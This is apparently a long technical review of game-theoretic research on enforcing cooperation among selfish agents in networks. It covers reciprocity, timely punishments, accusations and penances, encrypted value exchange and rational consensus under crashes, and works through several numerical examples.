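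Let q be the probability that an agent misses a message and p̄ the average number of neighbours to which it forwards each one it receives. If forwarding to one neighbour costs 1, the agent's payoff per message is

(1 − q)(β − p̄).

Punishment can sustain cooperation only if β > p̄, since otherwise an agent does at least as well by never forwarding anything. The aim is to sustain cooperation with β as close to p̄ as possible.

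Under direct reciprocity, only the victim punishes, by sending the defector nothing for k rounds. Suppose that an agent normally forwards messages to some neighbour with probability p, and that its chance of missing a message rises from q to q′ once the two stop sending to each other. Even if everyone learns of every defection at once, cooperation requires

β > p̄ + [p/(q′ − q)] × [1 − q′ + (1 − q)/k].

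When p and q are both small, this is roughly β > 1/q. A more reliable system has a smaller q, so it needs a larger β.

For example, suppose an agent has 44 neighbours, each of which always has the latest message and forwards it with probability 0.1. The agent misses about 1% of messages, and p̄ is 4.4. If one neighbour stops sending, the agent still misses only about 1.1%. Even if this punishment lasts forever, β has to exceed about 96. With 88 neighbours, β has to exceed about 9,600.

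Under full indirect reciprocity, everyone who sends to the defector stops for k rounds. The defector then receives nothing at all, however many neighbours it has. A sufficient condition is

β > p̄(1 + c/k),

where p̄ is now the largest number of expected forwards that any agent faces after any history. The constant c, which is at least 1, limits how much better an agent's reception can be in one round than in the next. With 44 neighbours, c = 1 and punishments of 10 rounds, β only has to exceed 4.84, if p̄ never rises above 4.4. Very long punishments bring the requirement close to the limit of 4.4.

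Indirect reciprocity depends on accusations reaching the defector's other suppliers by a route that avoids the defector. A tree, where data flows outwards from the source, has no such route. The agents that receive data from a defector B are connected to B's suppliers only through B, so B can stop forwarding data and still receive it. Indirect reciprocity also fails in one-way rings. If the network has several routes from the source but accusations cannot reach some of B's suppliers, the range of β that sustains cooperation shrinks to nothing as forwarding becomes certain, because those suppliers keep B fully supplied.

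Timing can cause the same failure. If one supplier has resumed sending to B before another hears the accusation and stops, B may never go without. Vilaça and Rodrigues therefore have all suppliers punish over a common period, which they recommend making longer than the greatest delay in the news, d. With permanent punishment, the patience needed is roughly

δ ≥ (p̄/β)^(1/d).

If β is twice p̄, this gives 0.5 for a delay of one round, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten. These results assume that agents pass on accusations faithfully, whether or not they would want to.

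### Delay and the amount of cooperation

*Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) studies delay with only two players, such as two software vendors that each run an agent on each of n servers. One server becomes active in each round, in random order, and the two agents there play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets c if both cooperate and a if both defect, while a lone defector gets b. An agent that sees a defection sends out an alarm, which takes at most τ rounds to reach every server. Each agent that has received the alarm defects from then on.

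The game has a last round, but an agent that has heard no alarm does not know how many servers have already been active, so the players cannot reason backwards from the end. Mordo and colleagues average the gain from defecting over all the rounds in which it might occur, and find that full cooperation is an equilibrium if

b ≤ c + (c − a) × (n − τ)(n − τ − 1) / [(2n − τ)(τ + 1)].

With 100 servers, c = 2 and a = 1, cooperation can be sustained for a temptation b of up to 51.5 if alarms arrive instantly. The limit falls to about 5.8 if alarms take up to 10 rounds to arrive and to about 2.3 if they take up to 50. If τ is 99 or more, the condition reduces to b ≤ c, which never holds in a prisoner's dilemma. But if τ grows more slowly than n, as in networks with a few highly connected hubs, cooperation becomes easier to sustain as the system grows.

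Here, each player has its own agent on every server, so it never needs the other player's agents to pass on its alarms. The network therefore does not have to be 2-connected.

In other settings agents choose how much to contribute, and slow news makes them contribute less but does not end cooperation. Wolitzky (2013), whose results Nava summarises, considers contributions that lower the contributor's own payoff but benefit everyone else, when agents see only their neighbours' contributions. A simple grim trigger supports the most cooperation that a fixed network can robustly sustain. News of a deviation then spreads by contagion, without messages.

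If all agents are equally well monitored, the network matters only through the discounted number of agents who learn of a deviation. In a ring of four, two agents learn after one round and the third after two, which gives 2δ + δ². If all four are linked to each other, the other three all learn after one round, which gives 3δ. The extra links raise the total by only about 3% when δ = 0.9 (from 2.61 to 2.7), but by 20% when δ = 0.5 (from 1.25 to 1.5).

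In Wolitzky's model, adding links to a fixed network always raises the most that each agent can be induced to contribute. This is consistent with Laclau's finding that extra links can hurt, because Wolitzky's agents see exactly what each neighbour contributed. A new link therefore lets them watch one more agent without confusing them about whom to blame.

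## Changing networks: how soon a punishment must come

On a network that changes from round to round, the victim of a defection may not meet the defector again for a long time, or ever. The threat of punishment can then deter the defector only if it will meet another agent who could have heard what it did.

Suppose B withholds from A in some round. Vilaça and Rodrigues call a later meeting between B and another agent a punishment opportunity if news of this could have travelled from A to that agent beforehand, through a series of meetings that didn't involve B. B's next meeting with A also counts, because A already knows.

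The order of the meetings matters as well as who meets whom. Here are two networks on which three agents meet in pairs:

| Round | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B | A–B |
| 2 | A–C | B–C |
| 3 | B–C | A–C |

Suppose B withholds from A in round 1. On network 1, A tells C in round 2, and C can punish B in round 3. On network 2, C meets B in round 2 but hears about the defection only in round 3, which is too late to punish B unless they meet again. Both networks contain the same three links, which would form a triangle if they were permanent, and a triangle is 2-connected. A list of the links that appear therefore does not show whether agents can punish a defection.

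Now suppose instead that A withholds in round 1. On network 1, C meets A in round 2, before B can warn it. On network 2, B warns C in round 2 and C can punish A in round 3. Each network therefore allows early punishment of only one of the two agents.

### Defecting and then acting as if nothing had happened

An agent that defects can try to hide it. In what Vilaça and Rodrigues call an evasive strategy, B withholds its value from A once and then acts as if it had sent it. To do this, B keeps a false history that matches its real observations, except that it includes B sending its value to A. In each later round, B does what the protocol prescribes after the false history, making any random choices with the probabilities the protocol specifies.

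Until B's first punishment opportunity, nobody B meets can tell whether B defected. Divide the agents other than B into those that A's news could have reached and those it could not. Just after the defection, only A is in the first group. An agent still in the second group a round later has met only B and other members of that group. Those members act as usual because nothing unusual has reached them, and B acts as usual because it follows the false history. The agent therefore sees the same things, with the same probabilities, as if B had cooperated. The same argument then applies to the next round.

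Every agent that B meets before its first punishment opportunity belongs to the second group. These agents treat B as if it had never defected, and B's payoffs are also the same, apart from the 1 it saved. Even signed proof of the defection would not help A, because no copy could reach these agents in time.

### Why accountability fails without timely punishments

Vilaça and Rodrigues say that a set of allowed networks satisfies timely punishments if there is some number ρ such that, on every network in the set, each agent faces a punishment opportunity fewer than ρ rounds after each of its exchanges. The number can be large, but it has to be the same for all exchanges on all the allowed networks. If no such number exists, no protocol enforces accountability. The proof goes like this:

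1. Suppose that some protocol does enforce accountability among n agents. Let y be the difference between the best and worst payoffs that an agent can get from a single exchange. No agent has more than n − 1 neighbours, so its payoff in one round can vary by at most yn.
2. Choose ρ large enough that δ^ρ·yn/(1 − δ) is less than 1. This is always possible, because δ^ρ shrinks towards 0 as ρ grows.
3. Since timely punishments fails, at least one allowed network includes an exchange after which one of the agents, say B, faces no punishment opportunity for at least ρ rounds.
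4. B withholds in that exchange, which saves it 1, and then follows the evasive strategy.
5. Over the next ρ − 1 rounds, B's payoffs are the same as if it had cooperated.
6. After that, B loses at most yn per round. Discounted back to the round of the defection, all these losses together come to at most δ^ρ·yn/(1 − δ), which is less than the 1 that B saved.

So B gains by defecting on this network. This contradicts the first step, because in an oblivious-adversary equilibrium no agent can gain by defecting on any allowed network.

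With β = 2, an agent's payoff from an exchange is between −1 and 2, so y is 3. For ten agents with δ = 0.9, the greatest loss is 300 × 0.9^ρ, which drops below 1 when ρ reaches 55. If B's first punishment opportunity is 55 or more rounds away, nothing can deter B, even if everyone else would treat it as badly as possible for ever afterwards. The threshold is 6 rounds if δ is 0.5 and 797 if δ is 0.99.

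Vilaça and Rodrigues leave out the factor n when they choose ρ, although their final inequality includes it. In the example, they would choose 33 rounds, and at that distance the loss could still be as high as 9. Including n when choosing ρ repairs the proof.

The limit of 55 rounds is for the harshest possible punishment. If a single agent sends B garbage instead of its value, B loses only β. When β is 2 and this happens ten rounds after the defection, it deters B only if 2δ¹⁰ is at least 1, so δ must be at least 0.933. With δ = 0.9, the same punishment must come within six rounds. With a wait of 7 to 54 rounds, deterrence requires more than one such punishment, so it depends on how many agents punish B and for how long.

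### Delays that keep growing

A fixed limit is needed because even very patient agents may not cooperate if punishment is only guaranteed to be possible eventually. Suppose that A and B have no other partners and meet only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with the gap doubling each time. The victim of a defection can always retaliate at the next meeting, but the wait for that meeting grows without limit.

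With β = 2 and δ = 0.9, when the agents meet in round 16, all their later exchanges are worth only about 0.19 to each of them, less than the 1 that each would save by withholding. The future is worth even less at later meetings, so both agents withhold from round 16 onwards. Because both can foresee this, they also have nothing to lose by withholding in round 8, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting back to round 1, just as it does when agents know which round will be the last. A higher δ changes the round from which the future is worth too little, but such a round exists for every δ below 1.

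When delays do have a fixed limit, agents need more patience but can still cooperate. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) proves a folk theorem for players who see each other's moves after fixed delays, which may differ from pair to pair. In one example, three players each get 3 per round if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 4, then 2 per round while one of the others still cooperates, and 1 per round once everyone defects.

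If both of the other players see the defection at once, the threat of punishment deters it when δ is at least 1/3. If one of them sees it a round late, δ has to be at least 0.414. The threshold never rises above 1/2, however late that player finds out, because the other player responds immediately and lowers the defector's payoff from 3 to 2 in every later round. That loss alone is enough to deter an agent with δ = 1/2. Defection is harder to deter in changing networks because there may be no agent in a position to respond quickly.

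A larger system can also lose its advantage if delays grow with its size. In the server game of Mordo and colleagues, if alarm delays grow in proportion to the number of servers, adding servers makes cooperation easier to sustain only up to a point.

### File-sharing between groups

Vilaça and Rodrigues think file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent may fail the test, because users with similar interests exchange files often but users with different interests seldom meet. Suppose A mostly trades music with one group and B mostly trades films with another, and they meet once because both want the same file. If B withholds, A can warn the other music traders, who never meet B, but the warning won't reach the film traders, who meet B all the time.

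One agent that trades in both groups could solve the problem if it regularly meets someone who has A's news and then meets B soon afterwards. The timely punishments condition requires this to happen within a fixed number of rounds after every exchange between the groups, however rare those exchanges are. Vilaça and Rodrigues give the example without data, so whether real users behave this way would need to be measured.

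Some cooperation may be possible even where the condition fails, because the theorem rules out only protocols under which agents exchange values every time they meet. It does not rule out a protocol in which film traders exchange files with each other and music traders do the same, but nobody expects anything from a stranger. Agents would then need to know whether they were meeting a stranger or someone who trades the same kind of file.

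### The last agent to send

So far, the two agents in an exchange have sent their values at the same moment. In his thesis, Vilaça also considers meetings of several steps, in which messages go back and forth. One agent can then send its value before the other, and the agent that sends first still has something to lose during the meeting itself.

In the round-1 exchange on network 1, C will soon be able to punish B, but nobody will soon be able to punish A. If A goes first and sends nothing, B keeps its own value, so A saves 1 but loses β. A therefore sends. B now has what it wanted from A and could save 1 by sending nothing, but C would then punish it in round 3. A later punishment is needed only for B, because B sends last.

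Some agent always has to send the last message, even if the protocol adds more steps. If A demands extra messages from B as immediate punishment, B can ignore the demand. A could also send B a large amount of junk, which might be a burden to receive, but sending it would burden A as well. If the protocol requires such messages after a defection, one of them becomes the last message, and its sender would do better not to send it.

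Vilaça therefore replaces the condition in the 2016 paper with two. Under weak timely punishments, at least one of the two agents in each exchange faces a punishment opportunity within the time limit. No protocol can enforce accountability without this, however many steps a meeting has. Under strong timely punishments, both agents face one, and the news must arrive early enough for the punisher to act on it from the first step of the later meeting. The strong condition is necessary for one-shot exchanges, where both agents send in the only step and are therefore both last senders.

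Putting the right agent last requires some knowledge of the future. Networks 1 and 2 look identical in round 1, when A and B have met only each other. Suppose either network might occur, and punishment would come soon enough to deter only B on network 1 and only A on network 2. Then B should send last on network 1 and A on network 2, so whichever agent the protocol puts last will gain by withholding on one of the networks. Agents may therefore be patient enough to meet the weak condition on both networks and still not be sure of a successful exchange.

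The proof in the thesis also depends on the cost of the last message. In the 2016 version, a defector saves 1 by not sending it. In the thesis, the defector saves c, the lowest cost of any message, and punishment is certain to fail only if the greatest possible loss is less than c. For ten agents with δ = 0.9 and y = 3, reducing the cost of the last message from 1 to 0.01 raises the limit from 55 rounds to 98. A designer who can reduce this cost therefore has more time to punish a defector.

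### Accusations and penances

Strong timely punishments are enough to enforce accountability among patient agents if the values they exchange are worth far more than they cost to send. Vilaça proves this with a protocol under which agents have to pay for their past defections before they can receive anything. Each meeting has three steps:

1. Both agents send the accusations they hold. An accusation names an agent and a round in which that agent withheld its value. It expires after ρ rounds, where ρ is the number in the definition of timely punishments.
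2. Each agent pays for the accusations that the other holds against it. For each of the last ρ rounds in which it stands accused, it sends n penances, which are messages that serve only to cost the sender something.
3. If both have done everything required of them so far, they send their values. An agent whose partner fails to send a value at this point records a new accusation.

In steps 2 and 3, agents repeat the accusations they hold, so an accusation that is already spreading can cross up to three links in a single round. If an agent skips step 1 or 2, the meeting ends without an exchange of values, and its partner does not record an accusation.

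Suppose ten agents use this protocol on a network where A meets B in round 1, A meets C in round 2, and C meets B in round 3. B withholds from A in round 1, and A passes its accusation to C in round 2. In round 3, C shows B the accusation, B sends ten penances, and the two then exchange values as usual. Unlike under a grim trigger, B and C both still receive what they want. Once B stops defecting, its debts expire within ρ rounds.

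Let π be the cost of sending one penance, in units where everything else an agent sends a neighbour in one round costs 1. Receiving messages costs nothing. The protocol has to discourage two kinds of deviation.

An agent might refuse to pay. It can owe up to n penances for each of the last ρ rounds, so by refusing it saves at most 1 + nρπ. It also loses the other agent's value, so it will pay if

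β > 1 + nρπ.

Alternatively, an agent might do everything else but withhold its value in step 3. It could do this to all its neighbours in the same round and save almost n. Strong timely punishments guarantee that it will meet at least one agent with an accusation no more than ρ − 1 rounds later, and it will then have to send n penances, at a cost of nπ. Withholding therefore does not pay if

δ^(ρ−1) × π ≥ 1.

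The protocol requires n penances for each round with a defection because an agent may defect against many neighbours at once, but the condition on the network guarantees only one punisher.

With n = 10, ρ = 5 and π = 1.2, an agent could owe up to 50 penances, which would lower its utility by 60. So β must exceed 61. The second inequality requires δ to be at least about 0.955. In their proof, Vilaça and Rodrigues discount the punishment by δ^ρ, which is slightly stricter than necessary and raises the minimum to about 0.964.

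Vilaça's thesis defines valuable exchanges as ones where π is greater than 0, but the proof needs π to be greater than 1, and assumes it is. If π were 0.5, an agent with nine neighbours could withhold from all of them, save 9, and later lose only 5. The last line of the proof also multiplies π by δ only once, as if the punishment always came in the next round, although it may come up to ρ − 1 rounds later. The theorem still holds as long as π is above 1 and δ is close enough to 1.

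Heavier penances allow less patient agents to cooperate, but they also make it harder to get a defector to pay:

| ρ | π | β must exceed | δ must be at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 61 | 0.955 |
| 5 | 2 | 101 | 0.841 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 121 | 0.980 |

As the last row shows, agents in this protocol have to be more patient when news travels slowly, because the punishment comes later. β also has to be higher, because accusations stay valid for longer, which lets a persistent defector run up a larger debt.

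If everyone follows the protocol, nobody ever sends a penance. β is set high to cover the case of an agent that has defected in each of the last ρ rounds and must decide whether to send the penance it owes. An equilibrium in Vilaça's sense requires that following the protocol still be the agent's best choice in that case. Otherwise, agents that owed a lot of penance would stop sending it and could defect again without losing anything.

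Values of β above 61 are plausible for some data. Vilaça and Rodrigues give the example of private keys, which are tiny but may be very valuable to the recipient. For large files, the cost of sending is too high relative to the benefit. The required β also grows with the number of agents. With 100 agents, ρ = 5 and π = 1.2, β would have to exceed 601.

### Sending the key last

Most of an agent's effort in this protocol goes into the last step, sending the value. An agent that withholds the value therefore avoids nearly all the effort of the exchange, and the penances have to be large enough to outweigh that saving. A technique from peer-to-peer streaming makes the last message much smaller. In *BAR Gossip*, Li, Clement and colleagues (2006) have each agent send its data in encrypted form first and the key at the end. They call this delayed gratification because the receiver can't use the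 data until the key arrives.

Vilaça adapts the idea to his protocol. Agents send their accusations and encrypted values in step 1, any penances they owe in step 2, and the keys in step 3. An agent that drops out before step 3 never reads the other's value. An agent that reaches step 3 has already sent its own value, so withholding its key would save only the effort of sending that key.

A penance now has to cost only a little more than a key. Suppose a value takes up 32,000 bytes and a key 32 bytes, so that sending a key costs about 0.001. If each penance costs 0.0012, the largest possible debt for ten agents with ρ = 5 is 50 × 0.0012, or 0.06. The required β falls from 61 to 1.06, close to the minimum of 1 that any exchange needs. The required patience stays the same, because a penance still costs 1.2 times as much as the message a defector can withhold.

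Choosing a suitable size for the penances is also easier in this protocol. The earlier one requires a designer to know the agents' costs and benefits fairly exactly. Here, Vilaça and Rodrigues suggest making a penance larger than a key but smaller than a value, which does not require knowing β.

In the new version, agents send accusations only in step 1, so news crosses one link per round instead of up to three. On some networks ρ therefore has to be larger, and on others the news may no longer reach a punisher in time. The agents also have to be unable to break the encryption.

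Another difficulty is that an agent has to carry out its penances before it can check what it has received, and the encrypted message might contain junk. Vilaça relies on the fact that a sequential equilibrium allows an agent that has received a correctly formatted message to believe that its partner is following the protocol and that the message contains the promised value. This is enough for the proof, since the partner saves nothing by sending junk of the same size instead of the real value, but it would not reassure someone whose partner does not have the value.

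Li and colleagues rely on evidence instead. In their system, each agent signs a description of what its encrypted message contains. If the contents differ from the description, the signed messages prove that the sender cheated, and an auditor working for the broadcaster can have the cheater removed from the stream.

They also have a different way of getting the last sender to send. Partners in their system change in nearly every round, and their proof assumes that agents consider each exchange separately, so the system can't rely on punishment at a later meeting. Instead, an agent that is still waiting for a key asks for it again, up to a fixed number of times. Receiving each request lowers the silent partner's payoff, and the designer can make the requests large enough that ignoring them lowers it more than sending the key would.

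This threat is credible because messages in their system sometimes get lost. The waiting agent assumes its partner's key was lost, so it expects another request to succeed. In Vilaça and Rodrigues's model every message arrives, so silence can only be deliberate, and an agent would have no such reason to keep asking. Repeated requests would also be useless in the valuable exchanges described above, where receiving messages does not lower an agent's utility.

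Li and colleagues note that two parties cannot be certain of a fair exchange of keys without a trusted third party. More recent systems for selling data use a blockchain, a shared public ledger that can run programs, as the third party. *Plaintext-Scale Fair Data Exchange* (2025) builds on a protocol in which the seller proves that the encrypted file contains the right data, the buyer pays, and the seller then releases the key. Earlier versions made the encrypted file 10 to 50 times as large as the original, and the newer design avoids this increase.

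*PriME-Deal* (2026) leaves more of the checking until after the seller reveals the key. The seller first commits to the key by depositing its hash. After the reveal, the buyer has a short time to challenge the key on the blockchain. If the buyer doesn't challenge it, the sale is final. In both systems the blockchain settles the sale within the exchange itself, so a buyer and seller can trade even if they will never meet again and have no acquaintances in common.

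## What agents know and believe about the network and each other

Even if a punisher meets the defector in time, one of them may not know enough to carry out its role in the punishment. The defector may be unable to tell whether the agent it is meeting has heard about the defection, and an agent that receives nothing may be unable to tell why. Both must then act on their beliefs, and sequential equilibrium determines only some of these.

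### Beliefs as limits of small mistakes

Vilaça and Rodrigues derive beliefs by letting the probability of slips shrink to zero, as Kreps and Wilson do, but separately for each evolving graph G. If I stands for everything an agent has observed, the probability it assigns to a full history h that fits I is

μ(h | G, I) = lim Pr(h | G) / Pr(I | G).

Beliefs are consistent if some sequence of mistakes, with probabilities shrinking to zero, produces them. An agent therefore needs beliefs about what the others did in each network that could be the real one.

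Consistency often determines what a defector must believe. Suppose A has deviated, and everything it has observed could have happened on G with all the others following the protocol. Then A must be certain that, if G is the real network, nobody else deviated. This is because the probability of a history is a product with one factor for each agent. A remembers its own actions, so its factor is the same in every history it considers possible and cancels out, however many times it deviated. In the limit, histories in which the others followed the protocol keep positive probability, while any history that also requires B to deviate has probability zero.

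A defector in this position expects exactly the punishments that the protocol prescribes, and can't hope that another agent's mistake will disrupt those punishments. Victims and witnesses can hold a wider range of beliefs, because what they have seen may be consistent with several possible culprits.

### A defector that does not know whether to stay silent

Proofs of folk theorems usually punish a defector in this kind of exchange with mutual silence, as in the repaired grim trigger. That works only if both agents know that a punishment is due. Vilaça gives an example with five agents in which the defector does not know this. The network is either X or Y, and each agent sees only its own neighbours:

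| Round | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B | A–B |
| 2 | B–D | B–C |
| 3 | C–A–D | C–A–D |
| 4, 6, 8, … | (not needed) | C–B–A–E–D |
| 5, 7, 9, … | (not needed) | B–C–A–D–E |

Suppose A withholds from B in round 1. On network X, B tells D in round 2. D is the only agent that can punish A soon enough, so the protocol has A and D send each other nothing in round 3. On network Y, B tells C instead, and D knows nothing. By round 3 A has met the same agents on both networks, so it can't tell which network it is on and has to treat D the same way on both. If A sends D nothing, as the protocol requires on X, then on Y D sends its value, gets nothing back and sees what looks like a new offence.

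From round 4 onwards on network Y, A stands between B and C on one side and D and E on the other. Neither side learns anything about the other except through A, so A can tell them different stories. Let L be the discounted loss that D and E later inflict on A because of its silence in round 3. The protocol has to deter A in two situations:

- **A has never defected.** A could save 1 by withholding from D. It would then behave towards B and C as if it had sent to D as usual, and towards D and E as if it had defected against B and therefore owed D the silence. This costs it only L, so L must be at least 1.
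- **A has defected against B.** A is supposed to stay silent, but it could send its value to D at a cost of 1. It would then behave towards D and E as if it had never defected, and towards B and C as if it had stayed silent. This spares it L, so L must be at most 1.

With β = 2 and δ = 0.9, L is 0.81 if only D responds to the silence, by exchanging nothing with A in round 5. An A that has never defected then gains 0.19 by withholding. If E also does this in round 6, L rises to about 1.54, and an A that has defected gains 0.54 by sending. D and E could randomise to make L exactly 1, but L changes with β. Vilaça wants a protocol that works for every β above 1, because agents usually don't know each other's exact benefits.

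Network Y satisfies the timely punishments condition, so the only obstacle is A's ignorance. The argument also works only if A can make up whatever the other side would have told it. If agents could sign their messages, D and E might ask A for a complaint signed by B, which A could not produce if it had never defected.

Vilaça's protocol with accusations and penances avoids the problem differently. Agents show each other their accusations at the start of a meeting, so a defector learns what its partner knows before deciding whether to send its value. This isn't possible when the exchange has only one step.

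### A punisher whose silence destroys evidence

An agent that punishes by sending nothing also passes on no news. Vilaça and Rodrigues show how this can go wrong under a bounded protocol, one with finite memory that returns to full cooperation within a fixed time once deviations stop. Suppose the fixed time is five rounds and there are three agents. A meets B and C in round 1, B meets C in round 4, and C meets A in round 5.

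Suppose A withholds from both B and C in round 1. The only chance to punish A in time is its meeting with C in round 5, when the protocol has the two exchange nothing. Suppose also that if B withholds from C in round 4, anyone who could punish B will find out only if C tells A in round 5.

If C stays silent in round 5 whatever B has done, B can safely withhold from C in round 4, because nobody will ever report it. An exception requiring C to send to A when it has news about B would not fix this, because C would do better to ignore it. A knows that it has itself defected, so it expects silence from C and believes that nobody else has deviated. C meets no one else before full cooperation resumes in round 6. C therefore gains 1 and loses nothing by acting as if B had sent its value.

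Vilaça and Rodrigues call C's silence an unsafe defection. They prove that no bounded protocol with unsafe defections enforces accountability if agents hold "reasonable" beliefs, meaning that each agent adopts the simplest explanation of what it has seen. The simplest explanation has the fewest deviators, with each deviating in as few rounds as possible and treating all its neighbours alike in those rounds.

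B's reasoning in round 4 depends on the assumption that a deviator treats its neighbours alike. B knows only that A withheld from B itself, so it can expect C to stay silent in round 5 only if it assumes that A withheld from C too. If B thought that A had sent to C as usual, it would expect to be caught for withholding. By withholding in round 4, B would keep C from hearing about A's defection, so C would send to A in round 5 and report B.

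The belief that B was the only victim is also consistent, because if agents slip separately with each neighbour, withholding from B alone takes one slip and withholding from both takes two. Treating all neighbours alike is more natural for a machine that goes offline for a round than for an agent that picks its victims.

An equilibrium needs only one set of consistent beliefs to support it. The theorem therefore shows that silence fails under one plausible set of beliefs, but other beliefs might support it. The five-agent example is stronger evidence against silence, because only A deviates there and consistency alone determines A's beliefs.

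### Garbage in place of silence

In an exchange with a single step, an agent can punish its neighbour by denying it the value, sending it larger messages, or demanding larger messages from it. Larger incoming messages do not hurt an agent that loses nothing by downloading. Vilaça shows that demanding larger messages fails against an agent that never stops defecting. Each time the agent ignores a demand, the next has to be larger, until the demands reach its upload limit and further defections bring no additional punishment.

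The remaining punishment is to deny the value, which Vilaça does with a symmetric protocol. All agents always send messages of the same size, and they punish by sending garbage in place of the value. In the five-agent example, A now has to send D a message in round 3 on either network, whether or not it has defected, so D can treat any silence as a defection. In the three-agent example, C can punish A with garbage in round 5 and include its news about B in the same message.

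Garbage is also a heavier punishment than silence. An agent that exchanges nothing with its partner loses β − 1, while an agent that sends its message and gets garbage back loses β. With β = 1.1, a defector loses only 0.1 in a silent meeting, so it takes at least ten such meetings to cancel the 1 it saved by defecting. It loses 1.1 when it gets garbage once, which is enough by itself if δ is close to 1.

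Vilaça and Rodrigues leave open the possibility that silence can sometimes work. But they expect that a protocol using it would need complicated rules to identify the meetings where silence is safe, and that agents with limited memory might be unable to follow those rules.

### Players who know only their own neighbours

On a fixed network, players can punish by defecting even if they don't know what the whole network looks like. Nava and Piccione (2011), in *Efficiency in Repeated Two-Action Games with Local Monitoring*, study players who know their own neighbours but not anyone else's. In each round, a player must either cooperate with all its neighbours or defect against all of them. Punishing one neighbour therefore hurts the others too, and they respond by defecting, which spreads defection through the network.

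For each link, the two players keep count of how many defections each still owes the other, and a player defects as long as it owes any neighbour at least one. In an exchange with β = 2, a player answers a lone defection with two of its own. The original defector is supposed to cooperate during those two rounds, so its payoffs over the three rounds are 2, −1 and −1 instead of 1 each round. If it defects during the punishment, the count does not fall.

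Nava and Piccione cap these counts at two. They also describe a version without a cap, but it works only for perfectly patient players, who care only about their long-run average payoff. In that version, a player that had overlooked 100 defections by one neighbour would have to defect 100 times in return, against all its neighbours. For any δ below 1, the number of defections required can grow so large that the player would rather not carry them out.

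The cap causes a new problem on networks that contain rings. Defections travelling round a ring in one direction die out only if as many travel in the other direction, and with capped counts this is no longer guaranteed. A player that expects more defections to reach it from the far side of a ring may also no longer want to punish when it should.

Nava and Piccione solve the incentive problem by choosing beliefs under which no player expects this to happen. Under these beliefs, later mistakes are far more likely than earlier ones, and players with a single neighbour are far more likely to err than players with several. A player with one neighbour errs in round t with probability ε^(αᵗ), and a player with more neighbours errs with probability ε², where α is a small constant and ε shrinks to zero.

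For example, with four players, α = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a player with one neighbour errs with probability 10⁻¹⁰ in round 1 and 0.1 in round 2. If all four had only one neighbour, a single mistake in round 1 would be less likely than all four erring in every later round. A player with several neighbours errs with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

A player that sees an unexpected defection therefore concludes that its neighbour made a mistake and has no neighbours besides the player. If so, defections elsewhere in the network cannot reach the player through that neighbour, and the player can deal with each neighbour separately. Players can draw this conclusion only if they initially assign every possible network a nonzero probability.

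These beliefs can be badly wrong. Suppose four players, A, B, C and D, form a ring in that order. If A defects in round 1, B and D respond by defecting in round 2. C sees both its neighbours defect and concludes that they happened to make mistakes in the same round and that neither has any neighbour but C.

On networks without rings, cooperation returns within 3n rounds, where n is the number of players. On other networks, Nava and Piccione prove only that every player believes it will return. Their protocol is an equilibrium whatever probabilities the players assign to the networks, as long as none is zero. But the argument would not meet the standard of Vilaça and Rodrigues, who require a protocol to be optimal on each network separately. Under that standard, C cannot assume that B has no other neighbours when it works out what to do on the ring.

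Agents need no such beliefs under an unforgiving protocol. Nava and Piccione show that in a prisoner's dilemma like this exchange, defecting forever once any neighbour has defected is optimal whatever a player believes about the network. With β = 2, five players and equally important links, this protocol works if δ is between 0.5 and 0.625. It fails above that range because more patient players would rather tolerate one defecting neighbour than lose the cooperation of the others.

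They can still use the protocol if they treat the rounds as several separate games. With δ = 0.9, they could split the rounds into five games, with rounds 1, 6, 11 and so on forming the first and rounds 2, 7, 12 and so on forming the second. The discount factor between successive rounds of each game is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A defection in one game eventually ends cooperation in that game for everyone connected to the defector, but the other four games continue.

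### Crashes and lost messages

In the exchange model of Vilaça and Rodrigues, an agent that sends nothing has always chosen to, but real machines crash and networks lose messages. If one message in a hundred goes missing, an honest agent with nine neighbours appears to defect against at least one of them in nearly 9% of rounds, and a dishonest agent can blame the network for its silence. Sending garbage as a punishment doesn't solve this, because a lost message still leaves the recipient with nothing.

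In *Rational Consensus*, Halpern and Vilaça (2020) study how selfish agents can exploit crashes in a different task, where n agents must all settle on the same value, 0 or 1. Each agent prefers one of the values but would rather accept the other than have no agreement. Messages are free and always arrive, but up to f agents may crash, and an agent that crashes may reach only some of the others in its last round. Any agent can punish the rest by aborting, which prevents agreement. The protocol must also be fair, meaning that if c of the agents that don't crash prefer a value, the group must choose it with probability at least c/n.

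Halpern and Vilaça first require that no agent gain by deviating under any fixed combination of preferences and crashes, much as Vilaça and Rodrigues require optimality on every network. No fair protocol achieves this if even one agent might crash. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose A prefers 1 and all the others prefer 0. If nobody crashes, fairness gives the value 1 some chance of being chosen.
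2. If A crashes before sending anything, the others cannot know that anyone preferred 1, so they choose 0.
3. Now let A crash slightly later each time, so that one more of its messages gets out. At some point one extra message, to an agent B, first gives the value 1 a chance.
4. B prefers 0, so it pretends that this message never came. The others see exactly what they would have seen if A had crashed one message earlier, and they choose 0.

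B's lie changes only which value the agents choose. They still reach agreement, so a protocol designed to survive crashes would detect no damage. B gains in this case, but it might not know that it is in this situation. Halpern and Vilaça therefore consider agents who know how likely each combination of crashes and preferences is, and who maximise their expected payoff.

Even then, a simple protocol fails. Vilaça's thesis, which contains an earlier version of this work, describes a protocol in which all agents announce their preferences in round 1 and relay what they have heard for f more rounds. They then pick one agent at random from those they have heard of and adopt its preference. If more than f agents seem to have crashed, the others know that something is wrong and abort.

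Suppose B crashes in round 1 after reaching only A. If A pretends to crash too, nobody else ever hears of B. A's preference is already in the draw, and its chance of being picked rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1). A takes a risk, because if f other agents really do crash, its fake crash brings the apparent total to f + 1 and the group aborts.

Consider a case with ten agents, where A's payoff is 1 for agreement on its own value, 0 for agreement on the other value and −1 for no agreement. A gains by pretending to crash if the helpful kind of crash is more than 180 times as likely as f real crashes. Because f crashes are usually rarer when f is larger, a protocol built to tolerate more crashes can make it safer to fake one.

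Vilaça's improved protocol removes the incentive in three ways. Only agents that still seem to be running enter the draw, so an agent that fakes a crash gives up its own chance of being picked. Each agent splits its random numbers for the draw into pieces that reveal nothing on their own, which keeps the numbers hidden until the last round. Messages also carry random codes, which recipients must repeat to prove what they received. An agent that lies about what it received has to guess a code, and the others abort if they catch it.

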